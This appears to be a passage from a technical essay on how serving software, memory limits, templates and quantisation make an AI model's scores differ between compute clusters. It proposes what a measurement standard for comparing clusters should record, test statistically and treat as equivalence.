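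There were three faults. vLLM left out the marker that prompts the model to begin its reply, because a security rule made it discard an option that the template needed. When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a small data structure, and the template copied the structure's code into the prompt. vLLM's parser, which turns the model's text into a tool call, required an identifier like "functions.search:2" and discarded the whole call if the model wrote "search:2".

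After the two teams fixed the template, the count rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 1,007 and 971). More than 300 other calls were still invalid, often because the model called a tool that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component that restricts which tokens the model can choose, which vLLM lacked at the time.

If cluster A used Moonshot's service and cluster B used the faulty vLLM set-up, B's agent would rarely use tools and so would make few forbidden requests. An evaluator reading the policy log could easily conclude that the model on B was more cautious. The first warning would be in the records of why each answer ended, since 3,705 of the vLLM answers simply stopped, compared with 2,679 on Moonshot's service. To find the cause, the evaluator would need the model's raw output before parsing and the exact token IDs the model received, which vLLM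 recommends as the final authority.

The same record would catch a much smaller formatting difference. The chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts today's date, so when Cooper and colleagues ran tests across midnight, the model received different prompts. In the worst case, the date change made answers differ across GPUs on 37.6% of problems, when none would have differed otherwise. They could have mistaken this for a hardware effect, and fixed the date for their reported experiments. A hash of each prompt's token numbers would show the difference without revealing the prompt.

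Moonshot built its test because it thought the companies serving Kimi differed in accuracy as well as in price and speed. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a provider a fixed set of prompts and checks its tool calls and the reasons its answers ended against those from Moonshot's service. It is close to a reference workload for one model.

In results dated 15 November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists 1,958 tool calls for the Kimi K2 Thinking model on Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 on its faster one and 1,703 on Fireworks, an independent provider. All the calls were valid. Fireworks' total was 13% below the standard service's, while Moonshot's two services differed by about 1%, but the totals don't show on which service the model chose better moments to use a tool. Moonshot sells access to the model, so it has a commercial interest in a test that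 treats its own service as the reference.

### Limits and lost settings

Epoch AI tried a broader comparison. It ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions, and changed only the company that served the model. It found differences for every model, and they were often larger for newly released ones. Many had ordinary causes:

| Fault | Record that would reveal it |
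|---|---|
| The provider refused requests because it received too many | Error code and number of retries |
| The provider cut answers off below its advertised limit | Reason the answer ended, output tokens, requested limit |
| The answer took longer than ten minutes | Duration and error type |
| The model repeated itself until it reached the limit | Output tokens and the text |
| Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the setting for how long the model should reason | Settings as the server received them |

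The last fault made one model perform equally well at its low, medium and high reasoning levels. The evaluator had sent three different settings, so its own log would have listed all three. Only a server-side record could show that they never arrived.

Epoch AI reasonably counted errors as wrong answers after a few retries when comparing providers, but it doesn't do this for its published scores. If our two operators treated errors differently, B could lose several points on questions that never reached the model because B's server was busy.

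Memory limits can have a larger effect on agents. Anthropic found a 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench across six set-ups, which ranged from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no limit. Under strict enforcement, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With three times the recommended resources, this fell to 2.1%, but the score barely changed, because most of the agents whose containers had crashed would have failed the task anyway. With no limit, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4 points.

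An evaluator who looked only at crashes would underestimate the cluster's effect on what an agent does. Some agents succeeded with more memory because they could run heavier tests, and the log may not have shown an error when they lacked the memory to run them. The configuration record needs both the memory each container is guaranteed and the amount at which the system will kill it. On Anthropic's cluster these were the same, so a brief rise in memory use could crash a container.

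The effect depends on the test. On 227 software-repair problems from SWE-bench, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the models are known to have run with matching resources.

Hardware can also change a setting without anyone choosing it. For *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters*, Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues (2026) connected two small NVIDIA machines and measured their speed. The version of vLLM they used decides how many tokens to process at once based on the total memory the GPU reports. These machines report no total, so vLLM fell back to a limit of 2,048 tokens. This changed how it divided up long prompts, which can in turn change the order of addition. The network software can also switch to a slower connection without warning, which could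 cause time-outs. The start-up logs recorded both the token limit and the connection, so Bhimani and colleagues could check every launch.

The effect of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, is harder to estimate. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that its tests include long mathematics answers because short tests can hide the damage, but the size of that damage would depend on the model and the method. The record should list the precision of both the weights and the cache of intermediate results. Bhimani and colleagues found that several of NVIDIA's reduced-precision models also use an 8-bit cache, which a label describing only the weights would leave out.

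### Ranking the causes

These studies used different models and tests, so a ranking can only be approximate. The table also includes the evaluation harness and the interface to the model for scale. The figures for both come from Epoch AI, which cites the model developer MiniMax for the interface figures.

| Cause | Largest measured effect | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template and tool-call parsing | 83% fewer valid tool calls | Kimi K2, about 4,000 requests |
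| Interface to the model | 23 points | A MiniMax model on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents |
| Evaluation harness | 11 to 15 points | GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking on software repair |
| Memory and processor limits | 6 points | Claude on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Rounding, across chips and batch sizes | Standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.6 points | Four small models on 500 mathematics problems |
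| Misrouted requests | Up to 16% of requests; effect on scores unknown | Claude Sonnet 4 in normal use |
| Quantisation | No score effect in these studies | None |

The effects near the top are worst cases, and most disappear once somebody finds the mistake. Rounding is always present, but there is no obvious reason it would favour either cluster, so more runs will average it out. If a template is broken, more runs will only make the wrong result more precise.

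A cluster's software can therefore change a model's behaviour much more than its chips do, so the view that clusters matter little is roughly right only about the chips. Most of the records that would have exposed the large effects come from the serving engine, the container system or the harness, so a chip vendor's hardware monitoring would not have captured them. For the 4-point gap between A and B, the evaluator should first compare the prompts' token numbers and the reasons the answers ended, then the memory and time limits, and then the types of GPU.

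## What a measurement standard would have to specify

An evaluator can make those checks only if both operators kept the right records in the same form. A measurement standard would specify the records and their form before the first run. It would define the score, list the settings to record, set the number of repeat runs and state how large a difference matters. Existing rules, mostly written for other purposes, cover some of these requirements.

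### The quantity measured

Even "pass rate" needs a definition. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a task on each attempt. If the evaluator allows three attempts and counts any success as a pass, the chance of passing rises to about 94%. The same model could therefore get very different scores on two identical clusters. A usable definition might be the share of the 500 tasks that the model solves on its first attempt, within stated time and token limits, with cheating counted as failure.

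The definition also has to state whether the score describes those 500 tasks or all tasks of that kind. NIST AI 800-3, a report on statistics for AI tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers this distinction. It uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can estimate accuracy on similar questions, along with the difficulty of each question. If the evaluator only wants to know whether B handles these 500 tasks as A does, the uncertainty comes from the runs. Predicting how the clusters would compare on a customer's work adds uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

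Refused requests and out-of-scope tool calls need definitions of their own, including whether to count them per task or per request.

### The minimum configuration record

The speed tests that Bhimani and colleagues ran on small NVIDIA machines in October and November 2026 are a good example for the record to follow. The researchers analysed 846 measurement periods, covering 17 versions of open-weight models, and kept a full description of the set-up for each period.

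Each description includes the exact revision of the model and its tokeniser, because a publisher can change a model's files without changing its name. It identifies the container by digest and lists the engine's settings, the driver version (580.178.04), the GPU clock speed (2,418 MHz on both machines) and the software that sent the requests.

Hashes link the results to the evidence. Each summary includes hashes of the raw logs of requests, power and other metrics. The test program's code has a fingerprint, and the index rejects any record whose fingerprint doesn't match. At the end of the tests, Bhimani and colleagues listed the hashes of 3,952 files in a manifest. Their analysis scripts check the 972 files they need against that manifest and stop if any have changed.

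If B's operator used this method and someone later changed the score in B's summary from 290 to 300, the script would stop. The method wouldn't catch an operator who recorded a false score, or who replaced both the file and the manifest before publishing them. Sending the manifest to the evaluator as soon as the run ends would prevent a later replacement.

The record should also separate what the operator requested from what the engine did. Several of the models had the same 4-bit label, NVFP4. According to the start-up logs, three of them stored their weights in 4 bits but calculated in 16 bits, while others also calculated in 4 bits. For one model, the published settings specified 16-bit calculation in some layers, but the log listed only the 4-bit method. An evaluator with only the label would have had no reason to check for these differences. Bhimani and colleagues relied on the logs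 and did not observe the calculations directly.

They measured speed, using artificial prompts and answers of fixed length, so they had no need to record what a model was trying to do. A comparison of behaviour needs more fields about the task and fewer about the machine:

| Field | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the weights, tokeniser and chat template | Required | Show whether both clusters had the same model files |
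| Hash of the tokens in each prompt | Required | Reveals a broken template or a shortened prompt |
| Container digest, engine version and settings after start-up | Required | The same tag or default can hide different code |
| Precision of the weights, calculations and cache | Required | One label can cover several combinations |
| Harness version, task version, temperature and reasoning level | Required | Define the test itself |
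| Limits on tokens, time, memory and processors | Required | Can turn a correct solution into a failure |
| Hash of the policy rules, and the policy hook's other settings | Required for agents | Affect what the agent can do and what it tries next |
| Accelerator type and number, driver version | Required | Identify differences in rounding and speed |
| Result, stop reason, errors and retries for each task | Required | Allow a comparison task by task |
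| Batch size and scores of the top few tokens | Useful | Help explain why a word changed |
| Clock speed, power limit and delay of each answer | Useful | Help explain time-outs |
| GPU utilisation, temperature and energy | Unnecessary | Describe how hard the hardware worked |
| Rack position, serial numbers and job owner | Unnecessary | Identify a machine or person, not a behaviour |

Only the hash of the first prompt in each task has to match between clusters. Later prompts contain the results of the agent's actions, so they will differ as soon as the agent takes a different step on one cluster than on the other.

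A shorter list is also easier for operators to accept, and Balamurugan and Bush showed one way to decide which fields belong on it. When they stopped using numerical precision as an input to their model for predicting a server's speed, the typical error for 8-bit runs rose from 3.88% to 7.36%, while the error for 16-bit runs stayed the same. An evaluator could run the same test on a model that predicts pass rates. If leaving out a field never makes the predictions worse, operators probably don't need to supply it.

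### Reference workloads

Both clusters should also run a reference workload before and after the 500 tasks, to catch faults that the record misses. It could include prompts that require long answers, which a verifier can check token by token against a trusted copy of the model. It could also include prompts that require tool calls, to test the parser, and a few agent tasks with known memory and network needs, to test the containers.

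The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, recommends a lighter check in its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators would first try a small exploratory set and compare the results with the developer's published scores. The Network warns that lower precision, engine bugs or a wrong chat template can degrade a model in ways that are hard to see in a total score.

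The suggested size for that set is only two to five items. If a healthy model has a 62% chance of solving each task, it will solve two or fewer out of five about 28% of the time, so a poor result would be weak evidence of a fault. The check would probably catch a model that can't call tools at all, but not one that has lost 4 points.

The designers of a larger workload should deliberately introduce faults into a cluster, such as cutting the precision, removing a marker from the template or halving the memory limit, and check which ones the workload detects. They should also collect correct results from several clusters with different chips, so that the developer's or vendor's own service doesn't become the definition of correct behaviour.

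Some of the prompts should stay secret. An operator who recognised the reference workload could send it to its best servers and give customers something cheaper. The evaluator could prevent this by mixing secret prompts into ordinary traffic. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, the programme that NIST began in July 2026 also tests models on hidden datasets, but it hides them so that developers can't train on them.

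### Matching the tasks and repeating the runs

All the results for clusters A and B in this section are invented. The model solves 310 of the 500 tasks on A (62%) and 290 on B (58%). If the evaluator has only these totals, the standard error of the 4-point gap is

√(0.62 × 0.38/500 + 0.58 × 0.42/500) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 points. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to 10 points, so B could even be slightly better than A.

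The evaluator then obtains the result of each task:

| | Solved on B | Failed on B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on A | 270 | 40 |
| Failed on A | 20 | 170 |

The clusters agree on 440 tasks, and the whole gap comes from the other 60. The standard error is now

√(40 + 20 − (40 − 20)²/500)/500 ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 7 points. The gap is the same size, but chance is now a poor explanation for it.

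Matching helps because some tasks are much harder than others. The first formula allows for the chance that A got an easier set, as if each cluster had received its own random selection of tasks. Both had the same set, so the second formula removes that source of uncertainty. The improvement depends on how often the two clusters get the same result on a task. If A alone had solved 120 tasks and B alone 100, the gap would still be 4 points, but the standard error would be 3.0 points, almost as large as before.

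The evaluator still needs repeat runs, because the 1.5-point figure accounts for random variation within each task but not for anything that affected a whole run, such as heavy traffic on B that day.

Bhimani and colleagues repeated every measurement three times and restarted the server each time, because a new launch can change how much memory is free for the cache and how the software compiles the model. They also varied the order of the set-ups so that gradual drift wouldn't always affect the same one. Measured speeds usually varied by only about 0.4% between launches. Agents' pass rates vary much more, so three runs may not be enough to measure them.

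Suppose each operator makes five runs. The model solves 310, 302, 314, 299 and 305 tasks on A, and 290, 284, 297, 281 and 293 on B. The averages are 61.2% and 57.8%, a gap of 3.4 points with a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 5.2. The interval applies only to these 500 tasks, but the gap persisted across five launches on each cluster.

### From a difference to its cause

The evaluator next compares the configuration records. They differ in four lines: the driver version, the GPU clock speed, a minor version of the serving engine, and the memory limit for each task's container, which is 8 gigabytes on A and 4 on B.

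The matched logs show that memory is the place to start. Of the 40 tasks that the model solved only on A in the first run, 22 ended on B when the system shut down a container for using too much memory. A driver fault is very unlikely to have produced that pattern. The pattern doesn't prove that memory caused the whole gap, because the agent might have failed some of those 22 tasks anyway.

B's operator can test this by raising the limit to 8 gigabytes, changing nothing else, and running the tasks five more times. The model now solves 308, 296, 301, 310 and 300 tasks, an average of 60.6%. This average is 2.8 points higher than before, with a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 4.6, so the memory limit very probably caused much of the gap.

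Alternating runs with the old and new limits would be better, in case B's traffic was lighter in the second week. A's operator could also cut its own limit to 4 gigabytes. If A's score fell by a similar amount, it would be hard to think of an explanation other than the limit.

Changing several settings at once makes the cause of a difference in results much harder to find. Bhimani and colleagues ran an earlier set of tests in July 2026, when their two machines communicated through ordinary network software. By November they had switched to a faster method, and the top speed of one Llama model was 1.7 to 2.6 times as high, depending on its precision, when the machines shared the work of each layer. But they had also changed the software versions, one of the machines, the cables and the method of measurement.

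A single machine doesn't use the connection, so it served as a control. Its top speed changed by no more than about 1% between July and November. This makes the connection a much more likely cause than the new software, but Bhimani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the connection's effect.

### How close is close enough

After the memory change, the gap between A and B is 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.3. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes gaps of more than 2 points, so the result doesn't show that the clusters are equivalent. Bhimani and colleagues likewise don't treat an undecided result in their own comparisons as proof that two set-ups perform equally well.

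To show equivalence, the operators must first choose a margin, such as 2 points in either direction, and then collect enough data for the whole interval to fall inside it. Here is how the invented case develops, with a last row for 20 runs on each cluster:

| Comparison | Gap in points | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals only, one run each | 4.0 | −2.1 to 10.1 | Undecided |
| Matched tasks, one run each | 4.0 | 1.0 to 7.0 | Different in these runs |
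| Five runs each | 3.4 | 1.6 to 5.2 | Different |
| Five runs each, same memory limit | 0.6 | −1.1 to 2.3 | Undecided |
| Twenty runs each, same memory limit | 0.5 | −0.3 to 1.3 | Equivalent within 2 points |

A standard should require evidence of equivalence before anyone describes two clusters as interchangeable. A report of "no significant difference" is not enough, because the easiest way for an operator to get that result is to run too few tests. A single careless run is very unlikely to establish equivalence, because a small sample produces a wide interval.

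The operators should set the margin before they see the results and base it on the decision they have to make. A customer choosing the cheaper cluster may not care about a 2-point difference. A company that applies a safety rule to any model that scores above 60% might care a great deal if A scored 61% and B scored 59%.

A margin in points also works badly for rare events. If the model makes 2 out-of-scope tool calls per 100 tasks on A, then with a margin of 2 per 100, the rate on B could be twice as high and still count as equivalent. A limit on the ratio would be better, such as requiring the rate on B to be no more than 1.25 times the rate on A, though the operators would need far more than 500 tasks to check it.

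The configuration record also needs a tolerance for token scores, which vary slightly between chips, whereas hashes have to match exactly. That tolerance should apply only to the kinds of hardware and task on which it was measured. Balamurugan and Bush's speed predictions were off by 24% to 46% on five set-ups outside the range they had measured, and the true speed fell outside the predicted interval every time. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are a good reason not to apply a tolerance measured on NVIDIA GPUs to Google's TPUs.

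Showing equivalence takes many runs. Running 500 tasks twenty times on each of two clusters takes 20,000 agent runs. With five runs per cluster, the interval extends about 1.7 points either side of the measured gap, so the operators could show equivalence within 2 points only if that gap were 0.3 points or less. Evaluators with small budgets may have to accept a wider margin and report it.

### Missing results

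Suppose that in the first run, 15 of the 210 tasks that B lost never reached the model because the server was too busy and refused the requests. If the evaluator counts them as failures, B's score is 58%. Dropping them from B's total raises its score to 290 of 485, or 59.8%, but that comparison isn't fair either, because A is still scored on all 500 tasks. If A solved 9 of the 15, dropping the same tasks from both clusters gives A 301 of 485 and B 290, a gap of 2.3 points.

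The 4-point gap describes the service a user would have received that day, while the 2.3-point gap is a better estimate of how the model behaves once a request gets through. That estimate may still be biased, because long tasks send more requests and are more likely to have one refused. The standard should require both figures and the extremes. B would have scored 61% if it had solved all 15, so the gap could range from 1 to 4 points.

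A standard would also have to require operators to record failed launches. Balamurugan and Bush lost 80 of their 561 runs, or 14%, because a model was incompatible with the hardware or ran out of memory. An operator who deleted such runs would make a fragile set-up look reliable. Bhimani and colleagues left two models out of their analysis, one because its set-up limited it to four requests at a time and the other because several launches failed. They kept the 72 affected measurement periods in the published index, so readers can see what they excluded and why.

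Missing telemetry matters less when the results are complete, but the record should still give the sampling rate and the longest gap between readings. Bhimani and colleagues read one machine's GPU ten times a second and the other's once a second to reduce the extra load. They reported maximum gaps of 0.18 and 1.04 seconds.

### Changes of version

The network advises evaluators to number the versions of a test in three parts: major for changes to the design, minor for additions or adjustments, and patch for bug fixes. The number makes it easy to see which version produced a score, but it reflects the kind of change rather than its effect. For example, a bug fix to Kimi K2's chat template on vLLM more than quadrupled the number of valid tool calls.

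A safer rule would require the evaluator to run the old and new versions of the harness on the same tasks, on one cluster, before adopting the new version. If the scores are equivalent within the agreed margin, the old results remain comparable. If not, the evaluator starts a new series and reruns any old models that still matter. Balamurugan and Bush's software uses a similar test, replacing its prediction model only if the main errors don't grow by more than half a percentage point.

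New fields should be added to the record before anyone collects the data that depends on them. If operators started using a new 4-bit format in January but the record had no field for it until June, nobody could tell which results from the first five months used the format. Balamurugan and Bush follow this rule when they add a new kind of set-up to their tests.

### What existing bodies supply

The closest official document in the United States is NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST announced it as an initial public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. Its three parts cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The network's guide still linked to the draft in July. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, so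 the document isn't meant to set a pass mark.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), whose draft was open for comments until 6 October, presents a four-stage method for organisations to design tests for their own needs. That flexibility is useful to a hospital or a bank, but it makes results harder to compare between organisations that each design their own test. NIST's new testing programme avoids this problem by supplying the data, measures and scoring itself. It can therefore compare models fairly, but the results won't show how a model behaves on cluster B.

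The NIST centre that wrote AI 800-2, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), helps NIST staff and industry develop voluntary standards, so it could reasonably take on this one. Its latest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on 24 November and is open for comments until 22 February. Uplift is the extra help a person gets from an AI system, which is a different question from whether two clusters agree.

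In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in the first joint test by the international network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They reported that small differences in method could affect the results. This is good evidence that even expert government teams need common settings, though it doesn't show how large a difference to allow. Later joint tests covered several languages and AI agents.

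The network's guide of July 2026 covers much of what evaluators should record. It calls for full logs, the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all the settings, as well as several trials of each item and a statement of uncertainty. But it lets the evaluator's budget determine the number of trials, and it does not define the "substantial discrepancies" it advises investigating. Our comparison of 500 agent tasks and their refusals would involve testing both agents and a model's tendencies. The guide's scope excludes both, although the network notes that many of the guide's practices also apply to agents.

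The industry group MLCommons has stricter rules, but they are for comparing speed. Its MLPerf Inference benchmark sets standard scenarios and accuracy requirements, as Bhimani and colleagues note. In its "closed" division, companies must run an equivalent of the same reference model and usually reach at least 99% of its accuracy, which prevents them from winning by making the model faster but much less accurate. Applied to A's score of 62%, that rule would allow a drop of about 0.6 points. The two operators would need more than 30 runs each to confirm a difference that small, even if the clusters were identical. MLPerf can use this limit because its accuracy checks are much less noisy than agent tasks.

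Two ISO/IEC documents cover the general principles, though neither was written for agents that use tools. ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing laboratories to validate their methods and evaluate uncertainty, which would be a sensible condition for anyone who certifies clusters. ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, covers how to measure how well machine-learning models classify data.

The standard would need a shared reference workload for agents, a minimum record that covers both the chips and the agent's container, and a margin within which two clusters count as equivalent in pass rates and refusals. The network's guide, MLPerf and these two ISO/IEC documents provide none of these, so the two operators would have to agree on all three themselves.

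### Fixed and native configurations

A standard that fixes every setting could make the results comparable but unrealistic. If it required 16-bit weights, a batch size of one and no policy hook, A and B might get almost identical scores in a set-up that neither offers to customers. The network recognises this tension and advises evaluators to keep the scoring identical in every case, but to decide how far to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn.

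The operators can deal with this by running the tasks twice, once with both using the same settings (the fixed configuration) and once with each using the settings its customers get (the native configuration). MLPerf has a loosely similar arrangement, with an "open" division in which companies may change the model.

Together, the two results help identify the cause of a gap between A and B. If both score about 60% in the fixed configuration, but A scores 62% and B 57% in their native ones, B's own settings are probably the cause. If the gap appears in both configurations, the cause is probably something the fixed list left out, such as the chips or a hidden default. If it appears only in the fixed configuration, the common settings may suit A's hardware better, and customers have little reason to worry.

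Sometimes a cluster can't run the fixed configuration. Bhimani and colleagues planned to split each model's layers across two machines, but for one 4-bit model their version of vLLM lacked the necessary code. Two other models were too big for a single machine's memory. A standard would need to list the substitutions it allows and require operators to report any they make.

The native configuration can also let an operator cheat. B's engineers could adjust their prompts until their model did well on the 500 tasks, then call the result native. The network generally advises adjusting settings on one group of tasks and reporting scores only from a second group, typically 20% to 30% of the total. If B kept 125 tasks for the final test, the standard error of the matched comparison would double to about 3.1 points, the same as in the original comparison of totals. Requiring both operators to use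 settings that were already in service before they received the tasks would sacrifice less precision.

Running both configurations doubles the number of agent runs, to 40,000 in the 20-run example. The network has not settled what evaluators with few resources should do first. Here, they should run the native configuration first if customers are choosing between A and B, and the fixed one first if the operators want to know why their results differ.
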